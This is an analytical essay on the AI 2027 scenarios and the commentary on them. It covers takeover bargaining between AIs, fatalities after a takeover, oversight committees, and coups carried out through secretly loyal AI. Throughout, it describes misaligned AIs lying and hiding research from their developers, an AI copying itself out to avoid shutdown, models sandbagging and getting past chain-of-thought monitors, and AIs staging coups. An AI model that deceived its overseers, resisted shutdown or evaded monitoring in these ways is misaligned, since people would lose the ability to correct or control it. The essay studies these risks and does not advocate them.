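A rival AI helps people only if it takes their side. Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would make deals with one another instead of with humans. One AI could report the others for a reward, and people can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. An AI that is lying to everyone to seize power has a harder time persuading its fellow conspirators that it will keep its word.

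Lukas Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer enough. In an invented example, two equally strong AIs can fight each other or join forces. If they fight, there is a 20% chance that people shut both down, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning all future resources, so each can expect 40%. If they join forces, they have a 90% chance of success, so an equal split is worth 45% to each. An AI that always wants more would therefore refuse any offer from humans below 45%. An AI that cares mainly about its first small share might accept a guaranteed 1%. Davidson and Finnveden largely agree about this, and nobody knows which kind of AI training would produce. Davidson also accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, but humans might not.

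The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario from early 2026, explores the bargaining in more detail. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with China's leading AI. Each would like to betray the other eventually, but neither can take power alone, so the partnership holds. They can't reliably defeat a third AI, which is aligned and has most of America's computing power behind it, so the three agree to divide space. The misaligned AIs take three quarters, and the aligned one gets the rest along with the Earth, where humanity survives. A new Consensus-1 enforces the agreement.

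Kokotajlo commented that he hadn't previously thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs would cooperate in those circumstances. The follow-up's author tried endings without Consensus-1 and was surprised to arrive at it again, but acknowledged having taken the idea from AI 2027, so this is weak evidence that real AIs would think of it. The follow-up does show how much the race ending depends on no aligned AI taking part in the bargaining.

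### Why would an AI that had won kill people?

By 2030, Consensus-1 no longer needs to kill anyone to win. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, distinguishes deaths that help an AI take power from deaths caused by its later industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. He thinks an AI that actively wanted to kill people is possible but unlikely. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that. It might also spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so.

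Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that an AI which took over would have at least some small reason of this kind. The reason might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, if several AIs were competing and couldn't coordinate, or if the AI never got round to such a minor priority. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway. The expected share of people who die is then 25% + (75% × 35%), or about half. One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

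In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks people would fight back rather than passively let factories destroy their surroundings, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. In AI 2027, however, Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media so completely that people hardly resist. It would give up very little by sparing them, and it already goes to the trouble of scanning their brains. (Greenblatt counts scanning people against their will as killing them.) But Agent-4 is nearly indifferent to people, and just as builders don't usually reroute a road around an anthill, it may not make even a small sacrifice to spare them.

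On Greenblatt's figures, extinction is therefore less certain than the loss of control that comes before it, so Lifland's claim that the outcome is overdetermined fits the loss of control better. Greenblatt thinks any survivors would still have no say in what happened next, and that the future would probably be much worse than the one people could have had.

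## What happens if the company slows down?

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fear that Agent-4 is misaligned. Many people at OpenBrain still want to race, so the company doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. It first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts. The copies then have to write to one another in English on the workplace chat program, where weaker AIs are fast enough to read every message.

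Lying becomes much harder for Agent-4, because it has told OpenBrain many lies and copies that can't agree on a story have to keep inventing new lies to protect the old ones. The safety team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had such detectors, but they gave so many false alarms that people ignored them. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it about five times as much expertise as before.

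The researchers get their decisive evidence by questioning saved versions of Agent-4 separately, as detectives question suspects. They isolate versions from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research into how neural networks work inside. Every version gives the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for people to understand. But the researchers are experts, and when they keep asking about details, the versions contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a network's internals and was hiding the results so that it could pass its own goals to its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down and restarts older models such as Agent-3. AI 2027 remarks that much weaker evidence would have convinced most people.

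### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

OpenBrain now needs a replacement it can monitor. Safer-1 starts from the same pretrained network as Agent-2 but has no neuralese, so it must reason through hard problems in written English. The researchers never reward its reasoning for looking good, because that could teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning while pursuing something else. They also add paraphrasers, programs that reword the reasoning to scramble any message hidden in the choice of words. For large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it and another carries it out.

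Safer-1 is still misaligned, since it trains on much the same tasks that gave Agent-4 its goals. It is safe to use only because people would see in its reasoning if it started to plot. It is also much less capable, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people working without it would be too slow, and trusts that it can keep Agent-4 under control. This is a large and alarming gamble, because Agent-4's main project was corrupting its successor. Yet AI 2027 mentions the arrangement only in a footnote.

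The researchers next look for training that instils the right goals. They try one method, read how the resulting model reasons, compare that with what the Spec asks for, and adjust. If a model reasons about how to make a failed experiment look like a success, for example, they know that training hasn't made it honest and can look for the tasks that rewarded the pretence. They go through many misaligned models. They might also hide the signs of training from a model so that it is harder for it to fake good behaviour, have AIs expose one another's errors in debates, and raise alignment's share of the training compute from about 1% to 40%. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without them.

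The result is Safer-2, which has the intended goals and still reasons in English. Safer-3 returns to a more powerful design like Agent-4's. Safer-2, which OpenBrain now trusts, can follow Safer-3's thoughts even though people can't. Safer-3 in turn designs and checks Safer-4.

| Model | Date | Capability | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Multiplier of 20 | People |
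| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Similar to Agent-4 in October | People |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Multiplier of 200 | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligence | Safer-3, if anyone |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes about three months to get back to the capability it had in October, and it reaches superintelligence only about four months later than in the race ending. The AI Futures Project's own policy proposal of July 2026 calls for a much longer delay, with superintelligence put off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

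### How OpenBrain affords the delay

Slowing down for even a few months lets DeepCent catch up, and by December 2027 the two companies have AIs of similar ability. OpenBrain regains its lead with other companies' chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders accept this in exchange for concessions, including seats on an enlarged Oversight Committee.

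DeepCent has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, so OpenBrain's advantage grows from 2:1 to 5:1. This matters more than it would have a year earlier because AIs now do the research in both countries, and DeepCent can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with talented researchers. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and 40% by February. By then, Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1.

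China's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that DeepCent-1 has the same problem. They can't stop to fix it without falling further behind, so they choose an alignment method that is supposed to barely slow them down, and it fails. The American slowdown therefore makes only one of the two leading AIs safe. OpenBrain's larger share of chips allows it to pause and is one reason DeepCent can't.

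### The treaty and the secret bargain

China fears that the new gap in compute will become permanent. In December 2027 it wants both countries to slow down and considers war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merger of the two research programmes, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They reach no agreement, because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither believes it could catch the other cheating.

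AI 2027 describes four ways to check for forbidden training runs. One is for intelligence agencies to look for them with spies, satellites and hacking, though they might miss a run on a hidden server. The most reliable is for inspectors to confirm that the chips are switched off, but this is also extremely expensive. Each side would assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters. A cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. Research at that speed would matter little over a few months, but it would eventually favour whichever country had hidden more compute.

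A cheaper option is to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Both countries would help design and inspect the devices. They could then keep using their large data centres for permitted work, and a small secret data centre could not keep up with them. Finally, AI might make lie detectors good enough for officials to prove they weren't cheating, though politicians would have reasons to resist that.

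In February 2028, Safer-3 tells the President that he can hold back and let China win, race, or make a deal, and he decides to race. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's new AI, is probably misaligned, and offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, since it effectively runs security at the data centres. The talks make no further progress.

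In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't mind what happens on Earth, and it will even help overthrow China's government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want.

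The treaty is real, but it also serves as cover for the secret bargain. To enforce the treaty, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, as in the race ending. Consensus-1 also enforces the secret bargain. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, which the AIs had planned for years, then leads to elections.

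Verifying which AI runs on the chips protects a country only if it already has an AI it can trust. Inspectors can confirm that every chip runs Consensus-1, but that doesn't show them what Consensus-1 is for. China has to rely on a misaligned AI to explain the treaty, so it loses its government even though it verifies the treaty and complies with it.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of individual views, doubts that the two countries would cooperate so well. It expects both to continue research in secret. It argues that if one country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, opponents of the pause would take the models abroad and start again there. In its view, only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and one would be extremely hard to achieve. *AI 2027* partly agrees, since its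 governments sign no agreement until two superintelligences have arranged it.

### Can people rely on reading an AI's reasoning?

OpenBrain's plan depends on Safer-1's written reasoning being an accurate account of what it is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a model through its written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning to solve hard problems, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must match the computation that produces the answer. The monitor must also recognise harmful behaviour when it appears, and reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions would. Removing neuralese meets the first condition, and the paraphrasers and the rule against rewarding nice-looking thoughts are meant to meet the next two.

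Real companies have been moving the other way. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and shows no spontaneous attempts at concealment. No leading company has confirmed a switch to anything like neuralese.

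OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. It is also less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. These results come mostly from tests in which people asked the model to hide, and OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better alignment could explain the lower count, but so could reasoning that gives less away, if the flags depend partly on what the model writes.

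OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. If so, something like Safer-1 could still work. Deceiving a company for months takes a lot of reasoning, and a model that can do only simple reasoning without writing it down would have to write out most of its plan. This safeguard weakens as models do more reasoning without writing it down, and nobody knows how much unwritten reasoning a dangerous plot would need.

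Readable reasoning also helps only if someone reads it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running at the time.

The harder problem may be getting companies to accept slower progress in exchange for readable reasoning. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, and Davies and Bearman conclude from this that reputational pressure may not be enough. In the scenario, readable reasoning cuts the multiplier from 70 to 20, and OpenBrain can accept this only because the government gives it the chips of its competitors. A company with a rival a month behind would have a strong reason to keep the faster model.

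### Would the new training work in time?

MIRI's essay approves of dropping neuralese, adding paraphrasers and not training the reasoning directly, but finds a weakness in what OpenBrain does next. Safety researchers warn against training a model on the output of the tool that monitors it, because the model can learn to fool the tool. OpenBrain does not do this directly, but its researchers discard training methods whose models have bad thoughts and keep those whose models seem safe, a selection process that also favours models that merely seem safe.

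The chance that OpenBrain ends up with a good model depends on how often bad ones pass its checks. Suppose it tries 100 training methods, only one of which works, and the good model always passes. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass, and any model that passes has only a 17% chance of being the good one. If each bad model has a 0.1% chance, that figure rises to 91%. OpenBrain finishes in three months by trying many methods quickly, but this helps only if reading the models' chains of thought is an extremely reliable way to catch bad ones.

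Some flaws might never appear in the reasoning that researchers read. Researchers can see that a model isn't lying about today's experiment, but not how it will act when it is far more powerful and faces choices that nobody has tested. They may not need to get everything right at first. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, similarly proposes that developers of early AGI concentrate on catching and correcting misalignment, even if nobody has solved alignment in general. This approach is reasonable while people can still notice a mistake and retrain the model, as they can with Safer-1 and Safer-2.

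By the time of Safer-4, the researchers can no longer keep up. Almost a million copies of it work at 40 times human speed and tutor the staff. The argument that Safer-4 is safe looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests behind it. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the researchers won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The situation is nearly the same as in the race ending, except that the AI happens to be honest.

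If each of the steps to Safer-2, Safer-3 and Safer-4 had a 90% chance of going well, all three would succeed about 73% of the time. But the first step matters most, because if Safer-2 has a hidden flaw, its approval of Safer-3 is weak evidence that Safer-3 is safe, and the same is true of Safer-3's approval of Safer-4. The case for trusting a superintelligence therefore depends mostly on what people learned about Safer-2 in a few weeks around the new year. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded in teaching models the reasons for good behaviour, which suggests that fast progress is possible, but they did not test their method against the kind of training that gave Agent-4 its goals.

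AI 2027 acknowledges that the slowdown ending takes a lot of luck. Its closing note says that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is a best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through". The AI Futures Project wouldn't aim for this ending, but writes that many organisations, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. It adds that most people it has talked to at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all. In a harsher essay, MIRI finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and considers the race ending the only realistic one.

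### Would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 sees the vote go against it, loses its shared memory and faces weeks of questioning, but does nothing drastic. The same essay objects that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 in its training data and prepared for this, probably by copying itself out of OpenBrain's data centres. Kokotajlo has since conceded the point, calling it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

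He wrote this in a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. Steven Veld, its main author, changed the original story so that two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists.

Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, as it does in AI 2027, so it can let the next Chinese theft succeed. DeepCent has a copy before the memo about Agent-4 reaches the press. After the leak, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model from Elaris, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's reasoning. The results confuse the human experts. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

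The shutdown works at OpenBrain but does little to stop Agent-4. China later stops running its own copy too, but not before Agent-4 escapes to computers around the world. In November it posts its weights online and tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American power. More than a dozen countries begin to use it, and some put it in charge of weapons. It estimates that a takeover attempt would have only a 10% chance of success, so it works with China's AI to push the world towards war, and the two AIs then use the threat of war to bargain.

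In this version, a safe shutdown depends on the security in place before the President gives the order, and the AI to be shut down does much of the security work. One benefit of the close race is that the government has another capable AI to test Agent-4 and take over its work, whereas in AI 2027 OpenBrain has to fall back on Agent-3. Elara-3 is also aligned, which is partly Veld's choice, since he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Having more competing models might not have helped if all of them had been misaligned.

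The treaty is also much more painful in Veld's scenario. In AI 2027, tensions ease within weeks as the new chips arrive, but Veld's AIs estimate that making enough of those chips will take nearly a year. Until better checks are ready, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5% of the total. AI companies ration their services, the economy is in disarray, and people put up with stifling surveillance. Veld notes that even these measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

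Kokotajlo found the sudden crisis and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he takes them seriously because similar events often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. Veld thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into an attempted takeover and a world war. He wrote the version in which the deal holds, largely because that was easier to model.

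## Who holds power in the slowdown ending, and is that power legitimate?

If OpenBrain succeeds in aligning its AIs, they will follow human orders, so someone has to decide whose orders they follow. In November 2027, the Spec is vague about this but seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. In the slowdown ending, that authority moves to a committee of ten to twenty people, who may end up controlling everyone else's future.

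Most of the concentration of power happens when the President uses the Defense Production Act to fold five rival companies' AI projects into OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders could sue or hold out for enormous payments, but they accept token sums because they and much of their staff will join the merged project. The AI Futures Project writes that their cooperation makes the step legally and politically possible. America has about 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain can't easily absorb all of it because some is in small clusters, is used for critical work, or would be too hard to secure.

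The Oversight Committee then grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. In the reshuffle, people who have thought less about superintelligence lose out without realising it, because they accept titles that will mean little once the AIs are smarter.

### Two ways to seize control

A few of these people fantasise about taking over the world, though they don't put it that way even to themselves. Each can see their own power grab as a way to prevent someone else's. An executive might think that the President is about to demand AIs loyal to him personally, so the company had better act first. The President might think it crazy for an unelected chief executive to have so much power, and plan an executive order to "reassert democratic authority".

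One way a small group of executives and security staff could take power is by giving the AIs a secret loyalty. They could hide instructions in the AIs' training so that the AIs claimed to obey the company and the government while working for the group. These AIs would build their successors to be loyal in the same way. Once the army and the civil service depended on the AIs, the group could take over.

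The other route is to use formal authority openly. A president could argue that military AIs must obey the commander-in-chief. If their developers had rushed the training and stressed obedience more than the law, the AIs might follow any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. If the Spec requires AIs to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can also use that authority to order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. The AI Futures Project thinks this probably wouldn't be illegal.

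Either route could end in a military coup by drones and robots. It could also end more quietly, with one faction getting excellent political advice while its rivals get advice that subtly harms them. Elections might continue, with the AIs either faking the results or managing public opinion so well that they wouldn't need to fake them.

Twelve days after AI 2027 came out, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI would remove an old limit on power, which is that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AIs could replace all of them. They estimate that by 2030 a leading project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together the copies would do the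 work of 5 to 50 billion people.

That estimate assumes that AIs need no more computation than a human brain, which may be too generous. But the argument doesn't depend on having billions of workers. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would need only enough loyal machines to do the same.

This danger remains whether or not alignment succeeds. An AI that reliably follows orders is what a plotter wants. But in the LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AIs to carry out the coup, and could hardly use other people to control the AIs at the same time. Anyone considering a coup would therefore want to be very sure they could trust the AIs first.

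### What holds the committee back?

Nobody in the story attempts a takeover in 2027. Some of the people who could attempt one have scruples. Others don't, but they worry that their allies would back out or that the AIs would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the researchers who are working to save their lives. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a takeover harder, because it lets researchers spot a hidden loyalty to a person as well as a plot by the AI itself.

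The committee then adds more rules. Any change to the Spec needs the full committee's approval. The committee's formally approved orders take priority over those of individual leaders, and the AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. With help from staff and AI assistants, every member can also read the logs of everyone's use of the most powerful models, so a member who asked for a plan to oust the others would have to expect them to read the request.

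These rules sensibly protect the committee's members from one another, but they do little to protect anyone else from the committee as a whole, since they give the logs to its members and not to the courts, Congress or the press. If approval by the full committee means a unanimous vote, the first rule could even entrench the committee, because a single member could block a change to the Spec that put Congress in charge.

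Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend stronger measures. Independent groups would test whether AIs follow rules against helping with coups, and auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and their training code. AI companies would need security that even their own senior executives could not bypass. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

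*AI-Enabled Coups* also advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The merger in AI 2027 arguably meets that condition, since it gives OpenBrain time to replace Agent-4 with something safer. But it also shuts down the companies best placed to check OpenBrain's models, and the paper considers one leading project significantly more dangerous than several similar ones. The committee accepts that extra risk without any of the outside audits that might reduce it.

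### The election of 2028

By March 2028, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The President and his allies hold several of the committee's seats, the opposition has few allies on it, and the Vice President is the candidate of the President's party. Some members say the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to any candidate. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press.

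The committee could have decided the election and chose not to, which counts in its favour. But giving both candidates the same access to the AI still helps the government's candidate more, because only the government can act on the AI's advice about a crisis and take the credit.

The committee's restraint also covers only the campaigns. In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4, which has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. AI is the main issue of the election, and in March the Vice President is trailing badly because voters are angry about it. By September he leads by five points. The AI Futures Project attributes the recovery to the peace treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and greater openness by the administration. But a superhuman AI has also spent the summer improving voters' opinion of AI, which probably helped him.

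Voters also know only the part of the treaty that makes peace, which they welcome. Unlike the White House, they don't know about the secret bargain over space and China's government. They might well have supported the Vice President anyway, since avoiding a war matters more to most people than who owns distant planets, but they never get to vote knowing the full terms.

When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4. His opponent demands more information and says Congress should be in control. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, which satisfies most of the public. He wins easily in November.

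### Who rules the future?

AI 2027 suggests that the committee couldn't keep hard power forever while leaving democratic politics alone. Cheap AI would help people investigate who really runs their country, and they would demand that power back. The committee could allow only AIs that hide the truth about who holds power, but the scenario counts that as subverting democracy. Sooner or later, the committee would have to give up its power or use the AIs to keep it.

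The committee might give up power because some members want others to have a share. If their colleagues plotted against democracy, these members could alert the press or Congress. Congress couldn't do much if every AI in the government, industry and the army opposed it. But if the committee is split, the AIs won't serve just one side, and some members may be unwilling to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could then pass to Congress, and perhaps eventually to the public.

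The authors expect this to become easier as more people share control, because a larger group is likelier to include people who care about outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that one powerful person in a hundred would insist on sharing power. A committee of 15 would have only a 14% chance of including such a person, whereas Congress, with 535 members, would have about five. (Politicians aren't a random sample, so the real numbers could be better or worse.)

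On the other hand, some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing control and would try to override democracy if they expected to succeed. They could purge colleagues who objected, overrule them or buy them off with a slightly larger share. Others may have broken the law on their way to power and fear that honest, superintelligent investigators will find out. AI 2027 says the committee would also have perhaps "the most convenient path to power in history", because Safer-∞, the continually improving successor to Safer-4, might offer a plan that was bloodless, almost certain to work and democratic in appearance.

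A committee that seized power this way could probably keep it indefinitely. Today's dictators have to worry about their generals and bodyguards, but the committee could use AIs to replace even the people who helped it take over.

The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible and doesn't choose between them. It thinks the members most likely fought their main power struggle in 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen all of this, and that by 2030 each of them knows whether they have a secure hold on power. Everyone else may not know, because the cures, the basic income and the elections would look much the same whether or not democracy had survived.

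### Is any of it legitimate?

A government can be competent and generous without being legitimate. Legitimacy also depends on who authorised it, whether voters know what it does and can remove it, and what standing it gives to the people it affects abroad. At least four uses of power in the slowdown ending should be judged by these criteria.

| Exercise of power | Who authorised it? | What do voters know? | Can they remove it? | Standing of people outside the US |
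|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee | The White House and OpenBrain, by contract | That it exists, but few details | Perhaps the officials, but not the executives | None |
| Surveillance system | The US government | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Coup in China | The AIs, under a bargain known to the White House | Nothing about the plan beforehand | They never vote on it | Chinese citizens protest and later vote, without knowing of the bargain |
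| World government | The governments that join | That America controls it | Unclear | Formal membership under American control |

The committee does best on the first test. An elected president helped set it up and sits on it, and the Defense Production Act is a real law. But the committee was created by an amendment to a government contract with OpenBrain, which might be enough authority to supervise a company in an emergency but is very little for deciding what goals a superintelligence should have. A new president could presumably replace the officials, who hold about half the seats, but voters have no way to remove the executives.

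By 2029 the government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system. AI 2027 says some would call it dystopian, but it "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime", which leaves a lot to the discretion of the people in charge. Safer-∞ is so good at public relations that it smooths over much of the dissent, and the adviser on everyone's phone answers honestly except on certain topics. If voters approved the system under these conditions, their approval would mean less than usual.

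The legitimacy of the coup in China is harder to judge. It removes an unelected government amid widespread protests, and democratic elections follow, so Chinese citizens may end up with more say than before. But the secret bargain allowed for an American puppet state, and an AI able to stage a bloodless coup could also influence the elections that follow. Whether those elections are free depends on how people in Washington use Safer-∞.

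The world government is weakest on the last test. Countries join it under the name of the United Nations, but it is obviously under American control. Events similar to the Chinese coup have happened in other countries by then, so it isn't clear how many joined freely. In 2028 the committee discussed whether the Spec should balance the interests of all humans or just Americans, but mostly tried to avoid answering. Safer-4 expected to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies".

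The slowdown ending could fairly be called a dictatorship by committee, and *AI 2027* comes close to calling it that. In a note to the race ending, it compares Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart to the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a small group with the power to shape all later generations as it pleases. It then identifies the Oversight Committee as the Conditioners of the slowdown ending.

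The ending can also read as an American fantasy, since China's own AI betrays the country and other conflicts die down or end in America's favour. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* criticises the story for explaining the Chinese company in much less detail, and argues that OpenBrain is in practice OpenAI. On that reading, the merger means that a president gives OpenAI its competitors' chips. A commenter, S.K., replied that competition among American companies is friendlier because their workers exchange insights, and also cited the merger. Friendlier competition may explain why the executives could work together, but it doesn't give people in other countries any say.

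The risk of extinction justifies the committee's early decisions much better than its later ones. Everyone dies in the race ending, and if those were the only two choices, almost anyone would prefer rule by twenty people who let the rest of humanity live well. This is a good argument for the vote to slow down, and a reasonable one for merging the American projects in November 2027, when DeepCent was catching up and nobody had an AI they could trust. But by August 2028 the treaty has eased the danger of war, and the committee still doesn't publish the secret bargain or hand control to Congress. Neither step would obviously have brought back the risk of extinction.

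The authors don't offer this defence. They say that they would not aim for this ending and that it depends on several pieces of luck, including "virtuous people winning power struggles". The committee's rules don't ensure that such people win.

### The arrangements of 2026

Real governments have so far done much less to take control of AI companies than the government in the slowdown ending. On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The one-page accord calls for four layers of checks, including evaluations by outsiders and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

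*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord's commitments are voluntary. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

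The accord concentrates much less power than the Oversight Committee does. The companies remain separate, none gets another's chips, and no joint body sets their models' goals. The accord's text is public, so voters can read what the companies have promised. But Congress didn't vote on it, and people outside the United States had no part in it. It refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

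A voluntary accord is also a weak protection against the first route to a power grab, secret loyalties. An auditor could find a secret loyalty only with deep access to a model, its training data and its training code, and a voluntary accord can't force a company to give that access. The executives who decide how much an auditor sees are among the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider most likely to plant such a loyalty.

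## How far do the secret models run ahead of the public ones?

For much of 2027 in the story, almost nobody outside OpenBrain knows what its best model can do, and auditors can examine only the models that a company reveals. The gap opens in early 2026, when OpenBrain starts using improved versions of Agent-1 for its own research. It still releases Agent-1 that year because competitors have caught up with Agent-0. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, and Agent-3, which arrives in March, also stays internal. In June, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research while its customers still use versions of Agent-1.

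In July, competitors release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The release briefly narrows the gap between the public and secret models, but Agent-4 widens it again in September. The public learns of Agent-4 only in October, through the leaked memo.

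### Who knows about the secret models

In AI 2027, about 250 people know Agent-2's full capabilities. Fifty are government officials and 200 work for OpenBrain, 140 of them on making the models more capable and only 10 on alignment. The group also includes several Chinese spies, so the Chinese government knows far more about Agent-2 than the British government does.

OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI testing institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders. The agreement therefore never applies to Agent-2 and Agent-3, which work inside OpenBrain's data centres. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3, which Agent-4 makes obsolete a month later.

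Most officials, allies and voters therefore judge AI by products well behind the best models. Someone who tried Agent-1 in June 2027 could fairly conclude from it that AI still needs careful management. They wouldn't learn otherwise from employment figures, since a model used only inside OpenBrain doesn't replace workers elsewhere. OpenBrain's competitors don't start pushing for rules to slow it until July, when it already has the President's support.

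Few of the people who know about the secret models are in a position to object. In May the government requires security clearances for anyone working on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. When the evidence against Agent-4 appears, a handful of OpenBrain's researchers are the first to argue for stopping, but the company wants to continue.

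### Why the same delay hides more and more

Suppose OpenBrain always releases each model two months after first using it. When the progress multiplier (how many times faster AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress) is 10, OpenBrain makes 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. The last column below also counts growth in compute, which AI doesn't speed up.

| Point in the story | Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress hidden by a two-month delay | Total progress hidden |
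|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
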